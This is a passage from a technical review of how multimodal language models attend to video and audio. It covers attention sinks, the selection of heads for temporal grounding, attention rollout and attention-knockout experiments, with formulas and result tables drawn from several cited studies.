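A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it can't give every token zero weight when nothing matches. But its output can still be small if most of the weight falls on a token with a short value vector. For example, if a head places 0.95 of its weight on a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.05 on tokens whose value vectors have length 1, its output has length at most 0.145. The length could be up to 1 if all the weight were on the second group.

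*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) reports attention sinks in Qwen2.5-Omni. These sinks have shorter key and value vectors than other tokens, but their keys point in much the same direction as the query vectors, so their attention scores remain high.

The first tokens of the input are natural candidates for attention sinks because, as *SAGE* (2026) explains, they remain visible at every decoding step. Training can add other sinks. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) studied models that recognise speech from sound and lip movements. It reports that the sink at the first token already exists in the pretrained language model, whereas sinks at the markers around the audio and video appear during fine-tuning. The model may come to use these markers as sinks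 because they occur in every training example.

### How to recognise a sink

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model, draw attention from unrelated words such as "knife" and "cup". The vectors of these tokens have very large values in components 1415 and 2533, as does the vector of the first text token. The components differ between language models but stay the same across layers and inputs. For a token vector $x$ with $D$ components, Kang and colleagues compute

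$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in S}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{n=1}^{D}x_n^2}},$$

where $S$ is the set of these special components. They count a token as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20.

Blocking the text's attention to these image sinks barely changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop. The sinks also contributed less to the text vectors than other image tokens did when the calculation included the value vectors.

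Most image tokens lie in the background, and sinks are somewhat more likely to lie there. On the Pascal-VOC dataset, 90.5 per cent of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9 per cent of all image tokens. On MS-COCO, the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 per cent. Sinks fall on labelled objects about half to two thirds as often as image tokens in general, but a background location alone is weak evidence that a token is a sink.

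Yoo and colleagues later found that the threshold does not carry over well to omnimodal models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it labels most tokens in the deep layers as sinks, including tokens that show a helicopter when the question is whether a helicopter is visible. They prefer an older criterion from text models, which requires a token's largest component to exceed 100 and also be more than 1,000 times the median size of all components in the layer. This typically leaves one sink per layer, such as the first token.

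One criterion is much stricter than the other. The share of a vector's squared length that lies in the special component is $\phi^2/D$. In the 7B model, which has 3,584 components, a $\phi$ of 20 corresponds to only 11 per cent, so the other components can still hold a lot of information about the clip. Under the stricter criterion, the largest component would hold about 99 per cent if the others followed a normal distribution, leaving only about 1 per cent for the rest.

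### Where and when sinks appear in video and audio

Liang and colleagues averaged attention by relative position in the clip on each of five benchmarks. This blurs peaks that occur at different moments in different videos but preserves any preference for a fixed position. The averages show sinks mainly near the start of the video and the end of the audio. Features common to many videos, such as an opening title, could also produce peaks in these averages.

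Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that video sinks are generally at the first token of a frame's grid. To see when sinks form, they measured the length of every token's vector at layers 0, 15, 30 and 31. One token in the system text has an unusually long vector by layer 15. No video token does at layer 30, but several do at layer 31. The text and video sinks have their largest values in the same three components: 318, 1819 and 1874.

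The text sink may form well before layer 15, since no layer between 0 and 15 was checked. Kang and colleagues report that in LLaVA-1.5-7B even the image sinks appear at layer 2, so the late appearance of video sinks is not common to all multimodal models.

In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which Suharitdamrong and colleagues measured, video sinks thus appear at the same layer as the sharp narrowing that Liang and colleagues found. Sinks may well cause part of this late peak, although neither group measured the peak without them.

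The size of that part depends on where the sinks are. If every pair of frames had an equally strong sink at its first token, all windows would gain the same amount of attention and the map over time would become flatter. Sinks can sharpen the map only if they are much stronger in a few windows than in the rest. The average peak near the start of the video suggests that this happens, but attention to real evidence could also narrow at the same layer.

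The late attention seems to matter little for short answers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked it in layers 31 to 35 on AV-SpeakerBench, a benchmark of four-option questions about people speaking in videos. Accuracy was 42.24 per cent both without blocking and when the last position could not attend to video, and 42.52 per cent when no text token could attend to video or audio. This test blocks sinks together with all other clip tokens, so it can't show how much of the late peak comes from sinks.

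Another possible cause of the peak near the end of the audio is closeness to the question. The last audio tokens come right before the question, and some heads may favour nearby positions, as the comparison of audio and video at equal distances suggested for the early layers. If closeness causes the peak, inserting neutral text between the clip and the question should weaken it.

### Early tokens in attention rollout

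In VideoLLaMA2, attention rollout drifts towards early tokens, although the raw attention weights do not show this drift. This raises the same problem, because the causal mask alone could produce much of the drift. In *FastAV*, Jung and colleagues also found it in video-SALMONN2, which interleaves video and audio.

Jung and colleagues tested whether rollout also identifies useful tokens. At the middle layer of VideoLLaMA2, they used different rules to choose which tokens to remove, removed the same number each time, and measured accuracy on AVHBench, a benchmark about false and mismatched sounds and objects.

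| Tokens removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 70.7% |
| random | 69.0% |
| least attention from the last token | 70.5% |
| most attention from the last token | 67.4% |
| lowest rollout | 74.5% |
| highest rollout | 64.7% |

Rollout gives the best result, but here it mostly separates audio from video. This model places all video tokens before the audio tokens, and the method keeps only the first 10 of 1,496 audio tokens. Removing the tokens with the highest rollout, rather than the lowest, mainly removes video. The table therefore shows that, after the middle layer, VideoLLaMA2 can do without audio more easily than without video on this benchmark. Most of the gain comes from questions about whether sound and picture match, where accuracy rose from 57.8 to 67.7 per cent. With ten audio tokens left, the model must have done most of any comparison between sound and picture before layer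 14, or answered on some other basis.

In video-SALMONN2, where early positions contain both sound and picture, the method keeps only the first four frames, then removes more tokens in later layers. Its accuracy on AVQA, a benchmark of everyday audio-visual questions, was 58.4 per cent, against 57.6 per cent for the full model. The evidence is unlikely to lie in the first four frames of nearly every video, so it is more plausible that the text tokens already held the information needed to answer, or that many questions could be answered from almost any part of the clip.

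Input order therefore explains the drift better than evidence does, though the pruning results do not rule out that both contribute. Researchers could correct rollout for the mask and also put the audio before the video in VideoLLaMA2. If the drift favours audio after the swap, it follows input order.

### What sinks carry

Researchers can safely delete sinks from an attention map if the sinks contain nothing about the clip, and evidence from image models suggests that they don't. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied two groups of sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B: tokens with unusually long vectors in the image encoder, and tokens that become sinks in the language model. Within each group, the vectors entering the language model were nearly identical from image to image. With both groups removed at the input, the average score was 52.8, compared with 52.7 for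 the full model. The attention that the language model's visual sinks had received moved to text sinks in the system prompt.

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on *FastAV*, found something quite different in audio-visual models. In *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs*, they selected clips that a model classifies correctly from the sound but not from the picture. Removing the sound made the model answer wrongly. They then copied the vectors of selected video tokens, at every layer, from the run with sound into the run without it. If the correct answer became more likely, those video tokens must have contained information from the sound.

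In Qwen2.5-Omni and two video-SALMONN models, copying sinks helped more than copying either a similar number of random tokens or the tokens that show the relevant object. The reverse test, for visual information in audio tokens, gave the same overall result, though the effect was weaker in video-SALMONN2+.

Jung and colleagues then compared the average attention that each sink receives from video tokens, $\bar A_{\text{video}}$, and from audio tokens, $\bar A_{\text{audio}}$:

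$$\text{MDS} = \frac{\bar A_{\text{video}} - \bar A_{\text{audio}}}{\bar A_{\text{video}} + \bar A_{\text{audio}}}.$$

A video sink with a low score receives attention mainly from audio tokens, and an audio sink with a high score receives it mainly from video tokens. These are called cross-modal sinks. Copying this half of the sinks restored about as much as copying all of them, and far more than copying the other half. The score does not explain how the information got into these sinks, because information passes from the token that receives attention to the token that attends. A video sink that receives much attention from audio tokens passes information to them, so it must have taken in sound by attending to earlier audio itself.

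The studies use the word "sink" for very different sets of tokens and test them in different ways.

| | Fan and colleagues | Yoo and colleagues | Jung and colleagues (cross-modal sinks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | images | video and audio | video and audio |
| Tokens counted as sinks | two groups that hardly vary between images | typically one per layer | a quarter to a half of the tokens |
| Test | remove them at the input | suppress attention to them | copy their vectors into a run without the other modality |
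| Result | no loss | accuracy falls by 4 to 14 points | more recovery than with random tokens |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how sinks are defined. Jung and colleagues start from Kang and colleagues' criterion, then select the tokens that meet it in the most layers. Yoo and colleagues found that this criterion also covers meaningful tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni. Many of the sinks that hold information may therefore be ordinary content tokens with somewhat enlarged components.

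The tests also measure different things, since copying shows that certain positions hold information that can change the answer, while removal shows whether the model needs those positions. Tokens can hold such information without being needed if the same information also exists elsewhere. The result of Fan and colleagues can't rule out cross-modal sinks, because an image model has no sound that a visual sink could pass on.

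The loss that Yoo and colleagues measured needs a third explanation. When they sharply reduced attention to the sink by setting the largest component of its key vector to zero, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni on DailyOmni fell from 54.14 to 48.62 per cent. A sink at the first token comes before the clip and the question, so the causal mask prevents it from containing information about either. Its value vector adds the same direction to the output whatever the video shows, which Yoo and colleagues describe as a shared bias. Suppressing attention to the sink removes this bias and shifts the weight to other tokens, whose value vectors are longer, so accuracy can fall even though the sink holds no evidence.

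The mask also limits which video sinks can contain information from the audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the video tokens of the first chunk precede all audio, so a sink there can't contain any. The sinks that create a peak at the start of a clip must therefore be different from the cross-modal video sinks. The random tokens in the copying experiment should ideally match the sinks in position, since later tokens can attend to more of the audio.

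### Controls that separate sinks from evidence

Four controls can help tell whether an attention peak comes from a sink, a striking scene or evidence relevant to the question. The table shows how each control should affect each kind of peak in a simple case.

| Control | Sink at a fixed position | Striking scene | Evidence for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an unrelated question | stays | stays | disappears |
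| Replace the clip with blank frames and silence | stays | disappears | disappears |
| Shuffle the chunks | stays in place | moves with its chunk | moves with its chunk |
| Leave sink tokens out of the map | disappears | stays | stays |

Asking an unrelated question is the only control that distinguishes evidence from a striking scene, but it can't distinguish a striking scene from an attention sink. Identifying all three therefore requires at least two controls. The unrelated question should have the same length and format as the original, so that its tokens stay at the same distances from the clip.

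A blank clip must keep the original number and order of tokens for its attention map to serve as a baseline to subtract. Even then, sinks that depend partly on content may move or vanish when every frame looks the same. Shuffling chunks does not remove a preference for the corner of the grid where each frame's tokens start, because every frame still has a first token. Shuffling also changes the context available to each chunk's tokens and can change the correct answer to a question about order.

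To leave out sinks, researchers must choose a criterion for identifying them. The looser threshold could remove the helicopter's tokens along with the sinks, while the stricter one could miss weaker sinks in the video. Researchers should therefore report the attention map under both thresholds, and remove the tokens only from the recorded weights. Blocking the tokens inside the model would change the query vectors in later layers, so the map would no longer show the original computation.

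## The few heads that find the right moment

Averaging attention over a layer's heads can hide a precise signal. In the earlier example, one head that places 0.8 of its weight on the right chunk raises the layer's average for that chunk to only 0.06. In *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking*, Du, Duan and colleagues looked for such heads by blocking heads one at a time. The models they tested take video without sound. The task is temporal grounding, in which the model is given a sentence describing an event and writes the event's start and end times.

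The usual measure for this task is intersection over union (IoU), the time the predicted and true intervals share divided by the total time they cover. If an event lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model predicts 15 to 25, the intervals share 5 seconds and together cover 15, so the IoU is about 0.33. Papers report the average over all questions, called the mean IoU or mIoU, as a percentage.

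### Scoring a head by blocking it

To score a head, Du and colleagues blocked its attention from the question tokens to the video tokens and left the rest of the model unchanged. The score is the resulting fall in accuracy,

$$\text{score}_{\ell,h} = \text{mIoU}_{\text{full}} - \text{mIoU}_{\text{without }(\ell,h)},$$

on 500 labelled examples. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so this means 1,152 separate tests.

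Almost all scores are close to zero. Some are slightly negative, meaning the model did a little better without the head. A few heads score much higher than the rest, although Du and colleagues plot the scores without giving figures for single heads. They keep the five highest-scoring heads in each model, including MiMo-VL-7B from Xiaomi and Molmo2-8B from the Allen Institute for AI. Scoring the heads on only 200 examples selected the same five, so the ranking doesn't depend on a few unusual videos.

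| Model | Layers of the five highest-scoring heads |
|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0, 14, 19, 20, 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 18, 20, 21, 27, 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15, 15, 18, 21, 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2, 19, 23, 33, 43 |
| TimeLens-8B | 15, 15, 15, 17, 18 |

Most of these heads lie in the middle and deep layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they span 42 to 81 per cent of the model's depth. That range ends before layer 31, where Liang and colleagues saw answer-token attention sharpen in a different 36-layer model.

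The head in layer 0 of MiMo-VL-7B can't locate an event that the whole sentence describes, because a query vector at that layer reflects only a single word and its position. The head may score highly because it matches single words such as "car", or because it supplies general visual content that later layers need. A high score shows that grounding depends on a head, but not that the head selects the right moment.

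The score can also miss heads when two attend to the right interval and either is sufficient, because blocking just one has no effect and both score near zero. A model's architecture does not determine which heads score highest. TimeLens-8B is Qwen3-VL-8B after further training on 100,000 grounding examples, yet the two models share only one of their top five heads, head 8 of layer 15.

Other researchers use similar names for quite different heads. *CircuitProbe* (2025) calls a head temporal if it places enough attention on the video, draws on several frames and covers a wide stretch of time. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one short event could rank highly in Du and colleagues' work but fail this definition. *Understanding Temporal Logic Consistency in Video-Language Models through Cross-Modal Attention Discriminability* (2025) ranks heads by the attention from text to visual tokens.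 It links a model's inconsistent answers about time to heads that attend strongly to the video but don't distinguish well between moments.

### From five heads to one curve over time

For each selected head, Du and colleagues average the attention weights within every frame, which gives each question token a curve over time. They then combine the curves, giving token $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \exp(-H_i/\tau), \qquad \tau = 0.5,$$

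where $H_i$ is the entropy of its curve. Because $\exp(H_i)$ is the effective number of frames, the weight equals one divided by the square of that number. A word that spreads its attention over 100 frames gets a weight of 0.0001, and a word that concentrates on 10 frames gets 0.01, a hundred times as much.

In the question "A man is exercising beside a car", the curves for "exercising" and "car" peak inside the true interval. "A" spreads over the whole video, and "man" responds to several people. Entropy weighting therefore favours the useful words here without needing a list of meaningful words. But low entropy shows only that a curve is narrow. A word that attends mainly to a sink would also get a large weight, so the method needs a further correction.

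### Subtracting what a blank video attracts

The correction repeats the whole procedure on a video of the same length with every pixel set to zero. Let $a(j)$ be the share of attention on frame $j$ of the real video and $b(j)$ the share on the same frame of the blank one, after smoothing both curves and scaling each to add up to one. The corrected score is

$$s(j) = \max\!\left(a(j)\,\log\frac{a(j)}{b(j)},\; 0\right).$$

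A frame scores above zero only if it receives more attention in the real video than in the blank one. Multiplying by $a(j)$ keeps frames with tiny shares of attention from scoring highly. For example, a frame with a share of 0.002 in the real video and 0.0005 in the blank one has a ratio of 4 but a score of only 0.003.

In this invented example, the first frame is a sink and the event is in frames 3 and 4.

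| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Blank video | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Corrected score | 0 | 0 | 0.330 | 0.075 | 0 |

The raw curve peaks at frame 1, but the corrected one peaks at frame 3. Du and colleagues average the corrected curves of the five heads and keep every frame that reaches 20 per cent of the maximum. The cut-off here would be 0.066, so frames 3 and 4 would remain.

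Next, they join frames separated by short gaps, using a window of five seconds, or three seconds for the short videos in the Charades benchmark. They then choose the resulting segment with the largest total score and extend it on each side by 10 or 15 per cent of its length.

The correction, like any blank-clip control, does not remove attention to striking scenes. Du and colleagues show a failure of this kind, where the heads give the true interval almost no attention and attend most to a more conspicuous segment.

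### Question tokens and answer tokens point to different moments

These heads can attend to the right interval during prefill even when the model then gives the wrong times. In one example from Qwen3-VL, a woman organises wired earphones between seconds 35 and 38, and attention from the question tokens peaks there. But attention from the answer tokens falls mainly on seconds 58 to 64, where the scene looks similar, and the model gives that interval as its answer.

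In a second example, a man films himself between seconds 78 and 89. The question tokens again attend to the correct interval, but the answer tokens attend mostly to the sink at the start, and the model outputs 0 to 2 seconds. On the QVHighlights benchmark, all five selected heads in both Qwen3-VL-8B and TimeLens-8B place more attention on the correct interval than a random baseline does.

Du and colleagues suggest that the question's nouns and verbs can match particular frames, while the digits of an answer have little visual meaning and leave attention open to distraction. But a wrong answer may also cause attention to land on the wrong frames. Once the model has written "58", later answer tokens may attend to the frames near second 58 because of that number. Such matches are easy in Qwen3-VL because its input has a written timestamp before each frame's visual tokens.

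Evidence from still images suggests that a word a model has already written can steer its attention. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) gave models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and asked for both answers in one response. Attention to the image was high when a model produced the word "strawberry" and stayed high at the next step, when that word became the input.

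Their main result also shows that attention during decoding can be well timed. Averaged over all layers and heads, attention to the image peaked when the model wrote the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it wrote the number. The peaks swapped places when the instructions reversed the order of the tasks. Blocking the image while the model wrote the fruit's name reduced accuracy in four models from about 65 per cent to between 15 and 37 per cent. Blocking it during the introductory words "The fruit in the image is" did not reduce accuracy.

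This is compatible with the drift in temporal grounding. Attending to the image instead of the puzzle requires a much coarser selection than attending to a particular moment of a video, and Gupta and colleagues did not measure which part of the image received the attention.

It is also unclear how much the answer tokens' attention to the video matters. In blocking experiments, *Causality Matters* (2025) finds that the final token gets temporal information mainly from the question tokens and very little directly from the video. If this also holds for written timestamps, an answer token could attend to the wrong frames and still receive the right interval through the question. An error in the answer would then have to come from how the model reads or converts that information.

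*Propose and Attend*, by Shalam, Ben Baruch and colleagues, checks a predicted time window for a video or audio event by scoring how strongly the answer's tokens attend to that window. In the earphones example, a wrong answer might score high because its tokens attend to the interval they name. The score can still work on average if answer tokens attend more strongly to correct intervals than to incorrect ones.

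### Cropping the video and asking again

Du and colleagues use the attention from prefill to correct doubtful answers. They crop the video to the interval the heads mark, ask the question again, and convert the new times back to the original timeline. For TimeLens-8B, they keep the full input but block attention to frames outside the interval, because that model was trained on complete timelines.

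The method keeps the first answer if the model assigned high probability to its digits or if the predicted interval already contains a frame near the peak of the attention curve. On QVHighlights, about 84 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers pass this test. (Shalam and colleagues find token probabilities nearly uninformative for judging predicted regions, whereas Du and colleagues find that answers with higher digit probabilities have a higher mIoU.)

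The benchmarks are the versions that *TimeLens* (2026) re-annotated by hand after finding serious errors in the original labels. The largest gain is 3.5 points, for MiMo-VL-7B on QVHighlights, where mIoU rises from 51.8 to 55.3. Qwen3-VL-8B gains 2.5 points on QVHighlights and 1.3 on each of the other two benchmarks. TimeLens-8B gains only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

These averages include the many answers that the method leaves alone. For Qwen3-VL-8B on QVHighlights, the gain is 2.5 points overall but about 15.6 points on the questions that the model answers a second time. The average time per question rises from 3.8 to 8.9 seconds.

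Replacing single steps of the method shows which of them matter. The figures are for Qwen3-VL-8B on QVHighlights.

| Version | mIoU |
|---|---|
| No second answer | 59.4 |
| Full method | 61.9 |
| Equal weight for all question words | 59.8 |
| Attention from the token right after the description only | 61.5 |
| No blank-video correction | 60.4 |
| Heads ranked 6 to 10 | 60.6 |
| Five random heads | 58.3 |
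| All heads | 57.5 |

Crops chosen by averaging all heads make the answers worse than no crop. This is the clearest evidence that a plain average can hide useful information about time. Using only the top head also reduces accuracy. Entropy weighting scores only 0.4 points higher than using the single token after the description, which can attend to the entire description.

The repair shows that question-token attention contains information about where the event is, because crops based on random heads don't help. It is weaker evidence that drifting attention caused the original error. A correct crop removes most wrong answers from consideration, and it also represents each frame in more detail, because the same budget of 14,336 visual tokens covers fewer frames. Either effect could improve an answer that went wrong for another reason. A more direct test would leave prefill unchanged and block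 the answer tokens' attention to frames outside the interval.

The method needs labelled examples to find the heads, although their videos come from different sources than the benchmarks. In all of these examples, the task is to give the times of a described event. The same heads may not matter for a question such as "What colour is the notebook?", where the model must find a moment but doesn't have to give its time. The method also assumes a single interval. In one failure, a small plastic bowl appears twice, the selected interval covers both appearances, and the second answer moves to the wrong one.

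None of these models received sound. In an omnimodal model, a head might attend to speech, video or both, and blocking only its attention to video would miss any role it has in processing audio. Repeating the test on Qwen2.5-Omni would require separate scores for audio and video, and questions about events that can be heard but not seen.

### Temporal information at the last position

Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, look for temporal information in the vector at the last input position instead of in attention. They run each video forwards and backwards with the same question and compute

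$$\hat\tau_\ell = \frac{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{fwd}} - h_\ell^{\text{rev}}\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{fwd}}\rVert},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at the last position after layer $\ell$. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this relative difference peaks at layer 20 of 28 and then declines. The peak is much smaller for the same videos when the question is whether the scene is indoors, or whether a week has seven days. Since only the question changes, the peak is specific to questions about time.

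Shin and colleagues conclude that the model acquires temporal information but doesn't maintain it. A falling ratio doesn't prove this, because if the difference keeps a length of 5 while the whole vector grows from 50 to 100, the ratio halves with no loss of information. Their intervention is stronger evidence. Adding the difference vector from layer 20 back into later layers raised accuracy on TempCompass, a benchmark of questions about time, from 73.4 to 75.6 per cent. Subtracting it reduced accuracy on questions about the order of events by 27.4 points but changed results on actions and speed by less than one point.

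This fading happens across layers at one position, before the model has written anything, whereas the drift that Du and colleagues describe happens between the question tokens and the answer tokens. The peak can also come near the end of the model rather than in the middle. In Gemma4-12B it comes at layer 46 of 48, which leaves almost no layers in which the information can fade.

Shin and colleagues also found that a few heads near the peak respond much more strongly than others to reversing the video. After the model applies the learned matrix that combines the heads' outputs, the differences are spread almost evenly across heads. The size of a head's contribution is not the same as its effect on the answer, so this even spread need not conflict with the finding that a small set of heads matters for grounding.

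### Learned combinations of heads

Another alternative to a plain average is to keep many heads and learn how to combine them. *ATLAS* (Dastmalchi, Cheraghian and colleagues, 2026) does this to outline an object throughout a video, given a sentence that describes it. It takes one generated token's attention maps from every head, from the middle layer to the last, and trains a small network to combine them, leaving the language model unchanged.

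On sampled frames from the Ref-DAVIS benchmark, the trained network scores 60.6 on an average of region overlap and boundary accuracy, while the plain average of the raw maps scores 10.1. On ReasonVOS, whose descriptions require more reasoning, the scores are 48.9 and 15.8. The gap probably makes the raw average look less informative than it is. Dastmalchi and colleagues rescale the average map and keep only values above 0.5, so one strong sink could push most of the object below the threshold.

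Their complete system scores 67.4 on ReasonVOS with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, against 41.1 for an existing method that selects a few localisation heads. Useful information may therefore be spread over many heads, even though their plain average is poor. Training on labelled object masks could account for part of the advantage, because the network can learn what objects usually look like. A simpler version that only computes a weighted sum of the maps reaches 48.3, and replacing the sum with a two-layer network raises this to 61.9, so most of the complete system's gain over the weighted sum comes from combining the maps more flexibly. A version with a single convolutional stage, which also uses neighbouring locations, does no better than the two-layer network, at 61.3.

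The system uses maps from single frames at high resolution and from the whole sampled video at low resolution. Without the component that passes information between frames, adding the video maps to the frame maps raised the score from 60.4 to 64.9 on ReasonVOS, but only from 77.5 to 79.1 on Ref-DAVIS. The larger gain on ReasonVOS suggests that the video maps help most when it is harder to tell from the description when the object is relevant.

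## Where the evidence enters the answer

An attention map shows how strongly tokens attend to one another, but not whether the answer depends on that attention. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, attention to video rises sharply at layer 31, yet accuracy stays the same when researchers block it. Conversely, a small attention weight may pass on the detail that decides the answer. To learn which attention matters, researchers have to change it and measure the effect on the output.

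The problem is older than multimodal models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text models, most of them classifiers. They found that attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the second, because Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights without retraining the model that computes them. They also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. A classifier of news articles scored 0.960 out of 1 with equal weights on all words and 0.964 with learned weights. But on hospital discharge summaries, learned weights raised a simpler model's score from 0.404 to 0.753, so they contained information about which words mattered.

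Those classifiers had a single attention layer. In a decoder with 28 or 36 layers, information can also reach the answer through intermediate tokens, so an attention weight in any one layer is even weaker evidence of what the answer depends on.

### Blocking attention over a window of layers

Attention knockout tests a connection between tokens by cutting it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced the method to trace how text models recall facts. To stop the tokens in a set $R$ from reading those in a set $S$, researchers change the causal mask in a window $W$ of layers:

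$$M^{(\ell)}_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } i \in R,\; j \in S,\; \ell \in W.$$

The blocked weights become zero, and all other connections stay open. The usual measure of the effect is the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer,

$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}.$$

If the probability of answer B falls from 0.60 to 0.45, $\Delta p$ is −25 per cent. Researchers then slide the window through the model and plot $\Delta p$ against depth.

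Blocking a single layer often has little effect because tokens can get the same content a layer earlier or later. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tried windows of one to eleven layers. The narrowest gave small, noisy effects, and the widest made it hard to tell where the effect occurred. They chose seven layers, while *Map the Flow* uses nine. Seven layers are 19 per cent of the 3B model and 25 per cent of the 7B model, so the results are fairly coarse. A dip at layer 18 means the model depends on the connection somewhere between layers 15 and 21.

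Even a wide window leaves other routes open. Geva and colleagues caution that information may already have passed between two positions in earlier layers. It can also travel through a third token, for example if "notebook" attends to the video and the last position then attends to "notebook". A small effect therefore shows that the model can do without a connection in those layers, though information may still pass through it.

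A large effect can also be misleading, because knockout puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. If a token places 40 per cent of its attention on audio, blocking the audio multiplies every other attention weight by 1.67, which alone may make the output worse.

Researchers often run knockouts only on questions that the model answers correctly, but these still include lucky guesses. On AV-SpeakerBench, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answers 42.24 per cent of the four-option questions correctly. If it answered some questions reliably and chose at random on the rest, about 46 per cent of its correct answers would be guesses. Blocking the evidence should have little systematic effect on those guesses, so the average effect probably understates how much the model relies on the clip when it does use it.

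### From frames to question words to the answer

*Map the Flow*, published in October 2025, applies knockout to video without sound. It mainly studies LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image-and-text model that the researchers trained further on videos. The model receives eight frames of 144 tokens each and answers questions from TVBench, a benchmark designed so that a single frame is rarely enough to answer a question.

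In the first stage, video tokens exchange information between frames. Blocking their attention to earlier frames in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer on all five tasks. The same intervention made little difference on most tasks in the original image model, so this exchange seems to develop during video training.

The researchers also blocked the exchange throughout the first half of the layers and measured what share of its correct answers the model lost. A model reduced to guessing would lose 50 per cent of them on questions with two options and 75 per cent on questions with four. The last column shows the measured loss divided by the loss expected from guessing.

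| Task | Options | Correct answers lost | Loss relative to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two scenes | 2 | 18.0% | 36% |
| Which action came first | 2 | 20.2% | 40% |
| An action or its reverse | 2 | 24.1% | 48% |
| Direction of movement | 4 | 44.8% | 60% |
| Number of moving objects | 4 | 60.8% | 81% |

Some of the errors were exact reversals. In free-form answers, "stand up" became "sit on a chair", and a sphere's movement to the right became movement to the left. The model still recognised the objects but no longer recognised the direction of time.

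In the second stage, video information moves into the question tokens, mainly in layers 6 to 20 of 32. In the third, information moves from the question tokens to the last input position, mainly in layers 16 to 25. It comes mostly from the words of the correct option, and the probability of that option begins to rise steeply at around layer 20. For questions about actions and scenes, video information moves directly to the option's words. For questions about a particular object, such as which direction a grey cube moves, it moves first to the words that name the object and then to the option's words.

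Knockout shows that these routes are necessary. To test whether they are also sufficient, the researchers kept only the three stages, each at the layers where it mattered, and blocked most other attention, including all attention from the last position to the video. The table gives accuracy on TVBench.

| Model | Attention pairs kept | Full attention | Selected routes only | Random pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
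| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 42% | 51.5% | 51.2% | 40.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 44% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 41.5% |
| Mini-InternVL-4B | 40% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 41.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58% | 55.2% | 57.2% | 22.2% |

(For the 13B model, the paper prints 37 per cent, but its counts of 14.3 and 32.2 million pairs give 44.)

Accuracy hardly changes with the selected routes, which is strong evidence that the last position doesn't need to attend to the video directly. The comparison with random pairs is less informative because random blocking also cuts connections within the text. VideoLLaMA3-7B's 22.2 per cent under random blocking is worse than guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped working properly rather than just lacked evidence.

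When the model got questions about an action or its reverse wrong, the information behind the wrong option still took much the same path through the question as in correct answers. The mistake seems to arise earlier, while the frames exchange information, and blocking that exchange made the wrong answer less likely in some of these cases.

### How much the exchange between frames matters

*An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, from August 2025, reaches the same conclusion about depth but a different one about the importance of the exchange between frames. It tests four video models of about 7 billion parameters, including LongVA and LLaVA-Video, on the benchmarks Video-MME, MVBench and EgoSchema. The researchers let the text attend to the video only up to a certain layer and varied that layer. Accuracy rose most steeply when the cut-off moved from 50 to 60 per cent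 of the model's depth. Blocking this attention after 60 per cent had little or no effect.

When they instead blocked windows of four layers, most windows made little difference, and a few, such as those around layers 12 to 16, accounted for most of the loss. For two of the models, they also removed all video tokens after layer 18. LLaVA-Video then used 64.3 per cent of the original attention computation, and its score fell from 62.4 to 62.0 per cent on Video-MME and stayed at 61.1 per cent on MVBench.

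Blocking attention between frames in every layer, however, reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas in *Map the Flow* the same kind of block eliminated up to 60.8 per cent of the correct answers. The benchmarks probably explain much of the difference. Many questions in Video-MME and EgoSchema don't depend on the order of events, and some don't need the video at all. Without access to it, the models kept between 48 and 70 per cent of their normal accuracy through general knowledge and guessing. The question tokens can also take information from several frames separately and combine it. That may be enough to recognise an activity but not to tell whether someone is sitting down or standing up.

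The counting method also widens the difference. *Map the Flow* counts losses only among answers that were initially correct, so a changed answer can only lower the score. Accuracy over all questions also includes wrong answers that become right by chance, which can offset some of the losses.

### Audio and video together

In June 2026, Suharitdamrong and colleagues extended these experiments to models that receive sound. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, using eight tasks from AV-SpeakerBench. A typical question names a cue in one modality and asks about the other, for example what a man says just before he puts on a red jacket.

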